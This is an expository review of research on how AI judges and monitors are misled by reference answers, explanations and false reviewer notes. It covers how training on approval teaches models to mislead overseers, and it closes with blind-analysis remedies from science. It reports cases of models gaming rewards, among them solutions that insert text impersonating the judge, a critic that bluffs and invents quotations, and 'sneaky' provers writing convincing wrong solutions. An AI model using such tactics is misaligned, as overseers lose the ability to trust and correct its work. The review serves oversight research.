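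Reasoning in writing reduced the bias in the verdicts but left the two directions about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments have true premises. A model's training would include few valid arguments for false conclusions, so the model could learn to treat validity and truth as much the same thing.

Stronger models seem to show little of this bias, at least on syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when a conclusion's validity matched its believability than when the two conflicted. The gap was 46.9 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B, but under 2 points for the four most accurate models, including Gemini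 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison is rough because it counts conclusions about made-up things such as "blargs" as unbelievable. A model that gets over 99% of the syllogisms right also has almost no room to show a bias.

Syllogisms are short enough for a strong model to work out in full. A better test for an automated judge is a long argument that the judge would have trouble producing itself.

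### Physics solutions with the answer withheld, hinted or certified

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions in numbered steps. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. The 237 solutions contained only errors the models made themselves. Physicists looked for the first false step in each solution, as did models in a separate debate, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but at least one false step.

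Eight language models then acted as monitors, each deciding whether a solution contained an error and naming the first false step. The monitors judged the solutions under several conditions:

1. The monitor saw the question and the solution, but no reference answer.
2. It also saw the reference answer, with a warning that this was unverified and might be wrong.
3. It saw the reference answer, certified as correct, with a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.
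4. It gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the certified answer and could change its mind.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Reference answer | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions where the monitor named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0.637 | 26.1% |
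| Unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Certified after a first verdict | 0.783 | 41.8% |

The monitors' large gain in balanced accuracy when given the certified answer doesn't by itself show that they became much better at checking physics. A few lines of code that flag a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference would score 0.888 on the same solutions without using any of the steps.

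The improvement came from flawed solutions with wrong answers, where certification raised the share that monitors flagged by 29.9 percentage points. When the answer was correct but the argument contained an error, the share fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0. So there was no evidence that certification helped on solutions where a monitor has to read the argument to find the error, and it may have made monitors worse at flagging them.

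Certification also hid the differences between good and bad monitors. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B scored 0.528, barely better than guessing, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 0.844. With the answer, they flagged 96% and 99% of the wrong-answer solutions, respectively. An organisation that tested both this way could easily decide that the cheaper Qwen3-32B was good enough.

The fourth condition shows the same effect on individual verdicts. After seeing the certified answer, monitors flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had initially passed, but only 18% of the correct-answer solutions whose errors they had initially missed. Some also withdrew correct flags.

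### Swapping the reference answer

These comparisons involve different solutions, and errors behind correct answers may be harder to find. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with seven of the monitors, keeping each solution the same and changing only the answer they certified.

First, monitors reviewed 82 solutions with wrong answers and were told that each solution's answer was correct. They flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer. They also flagged them 38.9 points less often than when they saw no reference answer, so the drop wasn't only due to losing the help of the true answer.

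Monitors even passed solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a monitor without the answer had named the exact false step. Monitors passed 98 of these solutions when the solution's own wrong answer was certified, compared with only 2 when the true answer was certified.

Then the researchers took 50 sound solutions and certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The flagging rate rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the argument, although every step was sound according to the reference labels. To a person reading such a report, a complaint about a specific line would look just like the result of a careful reasoning check.

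False certificates also misled stronger monitors. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it had no reference answer, but only 19% when the certificate matched the wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%. With false certificates, the two best monitors caught fewer errors than the weakest monitors did with no certificate.

Official answers can also be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or flawed in their physics. If a model reproduces one of those answers, a monitor that relies on the official key has a reason to accept the argument for it.

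### Is it wrong to trust the reference?

Deferring to a reliable reference is rational. Of the 237 solutions, 107 (45%) contained an error, but among the 154 with correct answers, only 24 (16%) did. A monitor that learns the answer is correct should therefore consider an error in the argument less likely, and a weak monitor may be right to trust the reference over its own reading of the argument.

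The same excuse partly applies when the monitors blamed correct steps. If the certified answer had been right, any solution that reached a different answer would have contained an error. The monitors also had to report the first false step, which encouraged them to name one.

Fable 5 is harder to excuse in this way. Without the answer, it wrongly flagged only about 4% of sound solutions. If it caught half of the flawed solutions with correct answers, it would flag 12 of those 24 and about 5 of the 130 sound ones, so around 70% of its flags would be right even though every answer was correct. A monitor that accurate should keep most of its flags when it is shown that the answer matches, but Fable 5 dropped most of them.

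The finding about correct answers with flawed arguments is much less secure than the result of the swap experiment. It rests on 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. In 22 of the solutions, a monitor that ignored the flaw would do little practical harm. Eight of these flaws were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that left the answer unchanged. Only two solutions had a real gap in the argument for the answer. In one, the question asked whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that an amplitude falls, and its answer was right by luck because the frequency falls too.

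Models also reach correct answers through bad arguments outside this one exam. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, had experts read models' solutions to university-level science and engineering problems, and found that 17% had a correct answer with a flawed derivation. They then tested judges on 2,530 solutions that were hard to check. GPT-5's ordinary chat version was right about the final answer 85% of the time, but right about the solution as a whole only 72% of the time. The version that reasons at length before answering scored 90% and 88%. Extra reasoning can therefore close most of the gap, but these judges had true reference answers, and Yeadon's results suggest that false ones would still mislead them.

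### When the judge already has an answer

A judge can check a conclusion without a reference answer by comparing it with what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to mark answers strictly against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The judges should still have accepted any answer that matched it. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the reference but contradicted its training. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points.

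This looks like the opposite of Yeadon's result, where monitors followed the reference too readily. I think the results differ because of how much the judges knew. GPT-4o has firm beliefs about school science, but few monitors would have had a firm view of the answers to these physics problems before seeing the certificate. In support of this, Lee and colleagues found that the drop nearly vanished when the judge already believed the wrong reference. In both studies, the judge compared a conclusion with whichever answer it trusted most.

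A correct result can also look wrong to a judge because the material it was given doesn't include that result. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses a program, such as the ID number of a rental car. The agent may have copied the ID from a long list of search results, while the judge sees only the beginning of that list. In one case, the correct ID was in the part the judges couldn't see, and all four rejected it.

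To test this, the researchers hid the source of a correct value past the point where the record was cut off, left a wrong value visible, and measured how often a judge scored the correct value above the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The four judges did so 92% to nearly 100% of the time when they could see the source, but only 40% to 49% of the time when they couldn't. With the full record, three of them recovered to above 98%. When a record is known to be incomplete, the sensible response to an unfamiliar value is uncertainty, but these judges tended to score the visible wrong value higher.

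### Plausible explanations

If the answer can mislead a judge, it seems natural to show the judge more of the reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares judges' verdicts on bare answers with their verdicts on answers shown with the reasoning behind them. On one set of factual questions, 23% of the answers were correct. The table shows percentages calculated from the paper's results for two of the judges.

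| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 50% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 86% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer only | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 8% | 44% |

The weaker judge accepted almost any answer that came with an explanation. The stronger one used the reasoning to find errors, but it also rejected far more correct answers. Its accuracy still rose from 76% to 84%, because most of the answers were wrong. But its ratio of detections to false alarms, d/h, fell from about 7.5 to 2.1. If it made errors at the same rates on work that was 95% correct, seeing the reasoning would lower its accuracy from about 90% to 58%.

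Tu and colleagues report that all the judges, even the strong ones, were more likely to accept wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest model to supply answers, had written the reasoning.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran a similar test with images, including medical scans and charts. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about images they could see. When the answers came without explanations, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong ones. Adding an ordinary justification lowered this rate by 12.7 percentage points, and adding a step-by-step rationale lowered it by 13.8. Arguments written to persuade, using 41 techniques, misled the judges no more than ordinary justifications did. Generic text unrelated to the question made the judges slightly stricter, so an explanation had to support the particular answer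 to make them more lenient.

The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% with an ordinary justification compared with 23.3% without one. Cai and colleagues concluded that explanations made the judges more willing to accept an answer, with no clear change in how well they told correct answers from wrong ones. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued the same about people judging syllogisms, that believing a conclusion lowers their threshold for accepting the argument. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hides the large increase in errors the judges missed.

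If the pass mark is the problem, stricter instructions should help. Telling judges to be conservative did raise their rejection of wrong answers, by about a quarter on average. But the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one model to a small loss for another, so an organisation would have to test the instruction on the judge it uses. Two of the fourteen judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more accepting in the main experiment, though Luna did on a different set of images.

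### Judges that can gather evidence

A judge with tools can run the code, query the database and look at the files without having to rely on anyone's explanation. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four models these tools and asked them whether an AI agent had completed its task. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

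In one task, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge opened the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there and passed the work. When its instructions included the note, the judge again confirmed that all 200 rows were there but failed the agent. Across the four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

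This kind of information is common in practice. A cheaper model may have screened the work first, or a colleague may have left a comment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that an earlier score from the same judge can remain in the input when the judge marks a revised version.

Brown and colleagues had other models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. For the two Claude judges, between 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals were cases of over-trust: the judge investigated much as before, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts somewhat more often when they investigated longer. That correlation is weak, and difficult tasks might cause both the long investigations and the reversals, but it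 gives no reason to expect that more effort would solve the problem.

Judges reversed fewer verdicts on some tasks where they could run tests, which fits the idea that judges defer less when they have decisive evidence. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was also easier to persuade them to fail good work than to pass bad work. The exception was a set of software repairs, where the agent's own passing tests may have made good work easier to defend.

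The best of four remedies was a single sentence telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this cut the share of correct verdicts that a contradictory note overturned from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. If a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 tasks and receives a contradictory note every time, the note alone would overturn 144 correct verdicts and correct 60 wrong ones. With the added sentence, it would overturn 40 and correct 24. The sentence is worth adding, but it also prevents some well-founded corrections. In about a third of the corrections, the note had prompted the judge to carry out a check that it had skipped the first time.

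## What a model learns when plausibility is rewarded

When an overseer accepts a wrong answer, the mistake usually affects only that answer. But if developers train the model on the overseer's verdicts, the mistake can also affect the model's future answers.

### How approval changes a model

The best-known way of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages:

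1. People rate the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two answers to the same question.
2. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these ratings. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts it until the answers people preferred tend to score higher.
3. The original model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training program adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

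Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a common way of making the last adjustment. The model writes several answers to the same question. For each answer, the program subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage. Suppose six of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the six has an advantage of 0.58 and each of the other two has an advantage of −1.73. The program makes the six more likely and the other two less likely.

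If all eight answers get a 1, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the question, even if three of the answers are wrong.

### Rewarding only what looks ordinary

Suppose an overseer approves every answer whose conclusion looks ordinary and rejects the rest. Training continues until the model gives only ordinary-looking answers. The table shows the effect on familiar questions and on hard ones, where many correct answers surprise the overseer.

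| | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and ordinary | 60% | 86% | 10% | 25% |
| Correct and odd | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Wrong and odd | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong and ordinary | 10% | 14% | 30% | 75% |
| **Approval** | 70% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| **Accuracy** | 70% | 86% | 60% | 25% |

On the familiar questions, 70 of every 100 original answers look ordinary, and 60 of those 70 are correct. Keeping only ordinary-looking answers therefore raises accuracy to 60/70, or 86%. But the overseer cannot see any of the remaining errors, and such errors have risen from 10 to 14 in every 100 answers.

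The overseer could have had the same 86% without training by rejecting the odd answers and using the rest. Training saves the overseer that work and provides an acceptable answer every time. But it also removes the overseer's only warning, because no answer looks odd anymore.

On the hard questions, 40 of every 100 answers look ordinary, and only 10 of those 40 are correct. Training lowers accuracy from 60% to 25% while raising approval from 40% to 100%. In general, this kind of training raises accuracy if the detection rate d is higher than the false-alarm rate h, and lowers it if d is lower than h.

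The overseer sees approval reach 100% in both cases and cannot tell them apart. If half the training questions were familiar and half were hard, approval would rise from 55% to 100% while accuracy fell from 65% to 55%.

For simplicity, these examples assume that the overseer looks only at conclusions and never changes their mind about what is ordinary. They also assume that training removes every odd answer and doesn't change the proportion of ordinary answers that are correct. In practice, developers usually stop training before every odd answer is gone, and many add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

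The least realistic assumption is that the model learns nothing else. Getting the answer right is often a good way to make it look right, so a model trained on approval might become better at the subject, but it might also become better at making wrong answers look ordinary. We can't determine from the arithmetic which will happen.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small open models that are long out of date. One model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short Python programs.

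For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

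They then asked 35 freelancers to judge answers about stories and 10 students to judge programs, some produced before the model's training and some after. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
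| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The students caught about 70% of the wrong programs the models wrote before training but only 52% of those written afterwards, although they spent slightly longer on each of the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

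In one programming example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test the student tried. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the student wrote. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which left the students more dependent on their tests. In the story task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the error easy to spot. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

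### What later work changed

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code behind the story results and makes those results look weaker. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o judged that this left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

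They then gave the full story to both a newer model and its reward model, and prompted the newer model to reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model stayed close to chance, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They repeated only the version with the general reward, without the human evaluation. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problems and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense programs.

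*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that cutting long inputs is common in training and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

That defence makes the experiment more relevant to conclusion checks. A reward model that has never seen the story can reward little except how convincing an answer sounds, so the experiment tests what happens when only plausibility is rewarded. But it is poor evidence of how often normal RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they think the original study exaggerates it.

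*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made assistants more likely to make positive claims, whether or not the claims were true. The increase was much larger when the assistant had no information about the feature it was describing than when it had been told something negative about it.

Raters also may not know what happens after they give their rating. A shopper, for example, might praise a confident recommendation in the shop and regret it at home. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw simulated consequences of an AI consultant's advice before rating it. In simulations and in experiments with people, training on these ratings made the advice significantly more useful than training on immediate ones, and users remained satisfied.

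### When the judge is another model

Newer models can still learn to win approval without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight verdicts on each answer, and the reward was the share that accepted it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

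Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answer was correct. The model had learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's own reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

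These tricks have little to do with whether a conclusion looks ordinary. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a judge that reads whole solutions has more weaknesses than one that sees only the answer. A developer without an answer key would have seen only rising scores and could not have known when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, the same model in a different role. The critic argued that each solution was wrong, and its reward was 1 minus the solver's. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. The critic's larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling.

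The critic also learned some bad habits. In early tests it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. In one version, they instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often bluffed and made up quotations.

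Kenton and colleagues also tried having the model write its solutions in numbered steps, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell quickly. The numbering changed how the solution looked, but the judge was still deciding whether the final answer was correct.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Outcome supervision gives a reward for the final answer alone, while process supervision gives a reward for each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the outcome reward as 1 if a verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. The process reward for a solution of T steps is a sum:

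R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Suppose a question asks for the cost of two tickets at £2 each, and a model adds the number of tickets to the price. It gets £4, which is correct, so outcome supervision makes the model more likely to use this method again. For three tickets at £5 each, the same method gives £8 instead of £15. Process supervision would not reward the addition, even when the total happened to be right.

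If the verifier has a reliable answer key, outcome supervision does not depend on what anyone finds plausible. But like a conclusion check, it can still reward bad reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on school mathematics problems in 2022. Models made about as many final-answer errors under both. But getting the steps right also required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback. Among solutions with correct final answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

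In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step-by-step feedback on harder problems. In one comparison, they trained reward models on the same solutions but with different feedback. A large reward model judged each step for some and the whole solution for others, while the rest were trained only on whether the final answer matched the key. Each trained model then picked the solution it rated highest out of 500 for each problem. Step-by-step feedback gave the best results with every amount of data, and the answer key gave the worst, apparently because it also approved solutions that reached the right answer by incorrect reasoning. This comparison measured how well the reward models selected solutions, but not what a model would learn if it were trained to score highly with them.

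Over the next two years, developers made most of their progress with outcome rewards anyway. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding correct final answers improved models' results in mathematics competitions such as AIME from poor to near-perfect in a year. But a proof has no short final answer to check against a key, so the researchers trained a verifier to judge whether proofs were complete and rigorous. They used it as the reward model for a second model that wrote proofs, and gave that model an incentive to find and fix as many faults as it could before submitting a proof.

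Researchers still disagree about how much good reasoning outcome rewards alone produce. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes the optimistic view and uses a language model to check the steps for logical errors. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a verifier has to work out the answer from the question and the written reasoning. Both could be right, since a reward can encourage good reasoning without guaranteeing it. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) presents a series of olympiad problems that models answered correctly through flawed arguments.

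### Are step ratings also judgements of plausibility?

Raters can also judge individual steps by instinct. If a step is 17 × 24 = 408, a rater can redo the multiplication. But if a step applies a theorem whose conditions the rater doesn't know, the rater may approve it because mathematicians often use that theorem in such places. This rater is still judging by plausibility, only on a smaller conclusion. Splitting up the work therefore helps only if the rater can check the step that contains the error.

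*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on step ratings often give high scores to steps that are plausible but incorrect. Part of the cause is that correct steps can greatly outnumber incorrect ones in the training data, since even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious error. A reward model can do well on such data by approving nearly everything that reads fluently.

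*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that models can exploit step rewards by writing long, empty steps. It also reports that solutions in two standard test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, each of which needs its own label. More labels mean more chances of a false alarm. If a rater has an independent 1% chance of objecting to each correct step, about 12% of flawless 13-step solutions will get at least one objection. If those objections fall mainly on steps that look unusual, training will discourage unusual methods even when they work.

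Developers can score the steps of a solution without asking for anyone's opinion. In Math-Shepherd, a method Yang and colleagues describe, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step. The step's score is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer, so a step from which 12 of 16 attempts succeed scores 0.75.

This replaces plausibility with an answer key, but the score measures how useful a step is to that particular model, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A wrong step can score well if the model often repairs it later, and a correct step towards a difficult proof can score badly because the model cannot finish it. Yang and colleagues report that such automatic labels can be less reliable than labels from people or language-model judges.

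### Training a model to be checkable

Another approach is to train the model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first shows why this might be necessary. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

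Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The researchers train the verifier to predict which of the prover's solutions are correct, using problems with known answers.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In its helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In its sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
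3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin another round.

The sneaky role matters because it keeps producing errors that look right to the current verifier. In the next round, the verifier learns that these are wrong, so the same tricks stop working, whereas checking only whether a conclusion is plausible provides no such correction.

Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and people judged them correctly more often. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. It was not obvious that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check.

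Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%. Successive verifiers generally took longer to fool, and the prover failed to fool some of the larger ones within a round. But there was no significant evidence that people found the resulting solutions easier to judge.

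The full game lowers the prover's accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The prover reached about 60% accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. OpenAI reports that the prover improved about half as much as the other model. The method also needs known answers for training, so developers would have to hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to questions without known answers.

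Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then keeps that answer but rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, while their own version of the original game reached 22.3%. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

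When the two jobs are separate, the overseer reads an argument written after the answer was fixed. This does no harm for a mathematical proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found the result. But on the 43% of test problems that the solver got wrong, the translator's job was to write a clear argument for a wrong answer.

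## Checks that do not depend on the conclusion

To catch errors in ordinary-looking work, an overseer has to decide what to check, and how closely, without letting the conclusion influence the choice. Physicists, journal editors and fingerprint examiners have worked on this problem, and most of their methods can be adapted to AI work.

### Hiding the result

Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 used different techniques, but all were about 17 kilometres per second too low. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, cite one suggested explanation, that an investigator looks for errors until the result is close to the accepted value, then stops. Someone who works this way removes the mistakes that push the result away from the expected value but leaves in the ones that pull it closer.

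Klein and Roodman also examined about 80 measurements of four quantities in particle physics. On the whole, these were closer to the averages accepted at the time than to the modern values. Early stopping would produce this pattern, though they accept that a fault in a widely used technique could too.

In a blind analysis, experimenters deliberately keep themselves from knowing their answer until they have finished the work. A group in Irvine, California, tested Newton's law of gravity this way in 1985. They knew one of their test masses only to within 1%, while somebody outside the group knew the exact figure. The group wanted to avoid a "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer began to look right.

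The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, used a hidden offset, which is a secret number that shifts the result. Muons are short-lived relatives of the electron. In a magnetic field, the direction of a muon's spin turns at a rate that undiscovered particles would slightly change. An earlier experiment had differed from the theoretical prediction by 2.4 parts per million, so even a small bias towards or away from the theory would have mattered. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, and earlier papers from the experiment describe the procedure:

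1. The clock that timed the detectors should have ticked 40 million times a second, but it ran at a secret rate between 39.997 and 39.999 million. Only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the rate, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022).
2. Five teams analysed the data, each with a second hidden offset of its own. A team chose a phrase, and a program converted it into a random shift of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction, without showing the team the number.
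3. When the teams had finished and others had reviewed their work, they all switched to one shared offset, still hidden, so that they could compare results.
4. After a unanimous decision that the analysis was ready, the collaboration learned the true clock rate and removed the offsets.

If the clock ticks 39.998 million times a second, a team that assumes 40 million will get a frequency 50 parts per million too high. The muon's rate is about 229,100 turns a second, so the error is about 11 turns a second, while the disagreement with theory was only about half a turn. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) explains that the collaboration made the hidden shift larger than the disagreement so that nobody could tell whether a result agreed with the theory. The shift stayed constant, so the teams could still see how much each correction changed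 their answer.

Evidence that blinding improves accuracy is mostly indirect, because nobody knows what the same physicists would have published without it. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks. After the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, the group published no further results on the subject.

Blind analysis usually takes longer, though Klein and Roodman reply that, in the examples they describe, the extra time went into checking the work more carefully before looking at the answer. Blind analysis can also hide a discovery. They quote a physicist who concentrated on reducing background noise in a search for a rare decay and later realised that the signal had been visible from the first day. Blinding also doesn't protect against a faulty instrument or a bad method that everyone shares.

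An overseer can easily hide an AI agent's result when it is a number at the end of a calculation. In the aquarium task, a reviewer could see the prices and the arithmetic but not the total, and would have to decide whether each price came from a reliable source. If an agent compares two treatments, a program can swap the labels at random so the reviewer doesn't know which treatment did better. Hiding the conclusion of a mathematical proof is much harder, because the reader has to know what the proof is supposed to show.

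### Reviewing the method before a result exists

Journals that publish registered reports review a study before there is any result to hide:

1. The researchers submit their question, hypotheses, method and analysis plan.
2. Referees review the plan and ask for changes. If it is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the study finds.
3. The researchers carry out the study and submit the full paper.
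4. Referees check that the researchers followed the plan and that the data support the conclusions. They cannot reject the paper because of its results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may come from researchers choosing registered reports for riskier ideas. But a 96% success rate is hard to believe, and the most likely explanation is that many ordinary studies with negative results go unpublished or are reanalysed to give a positive one.

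The difference looks smaller in sport science. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of hypotheses were supported in registered reports and 79% in ordinary papers. Counting only each paper's first hypothesis, the figures were 70% and 86%, but this difference could be due to chance because there were only ten registered reports.

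Writing a plan in advance may not be enough without the journal's commitment. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 psychology studies that had registered a plan with 193 related studies that had not, and found that the registered studies did not have a lower share of positive results.

These studies measure which results get published, and provide little evidence on whether referees find more errors when they can't see the results. Mahoney's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, since only 5 of the 14 referees who saw no results noticed the impossible sample. Removing the results takes away a reason to be lenient, but referees can still read carelessly.

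The main drawback is delay, because the first review happens before any research begins and can take months. The format also suits studies that test a definite hypothesis better than open-ended exploration.

With an AI agent, the delay can be much shorter. An overseer can ask for a plan and approve it before the agent starts. But a sound plan doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give an example from a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on video of walking flies. One programming language numbers the video frames from zero and another from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting, every label is attached to the wrong frame. The plan is still correct, the code runs and the graph looks normal.

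### Committing first

Sometimes an overseer needs to see a reference answer or another reviewer's opinion. They can still record their own verdict on the reasoning first.

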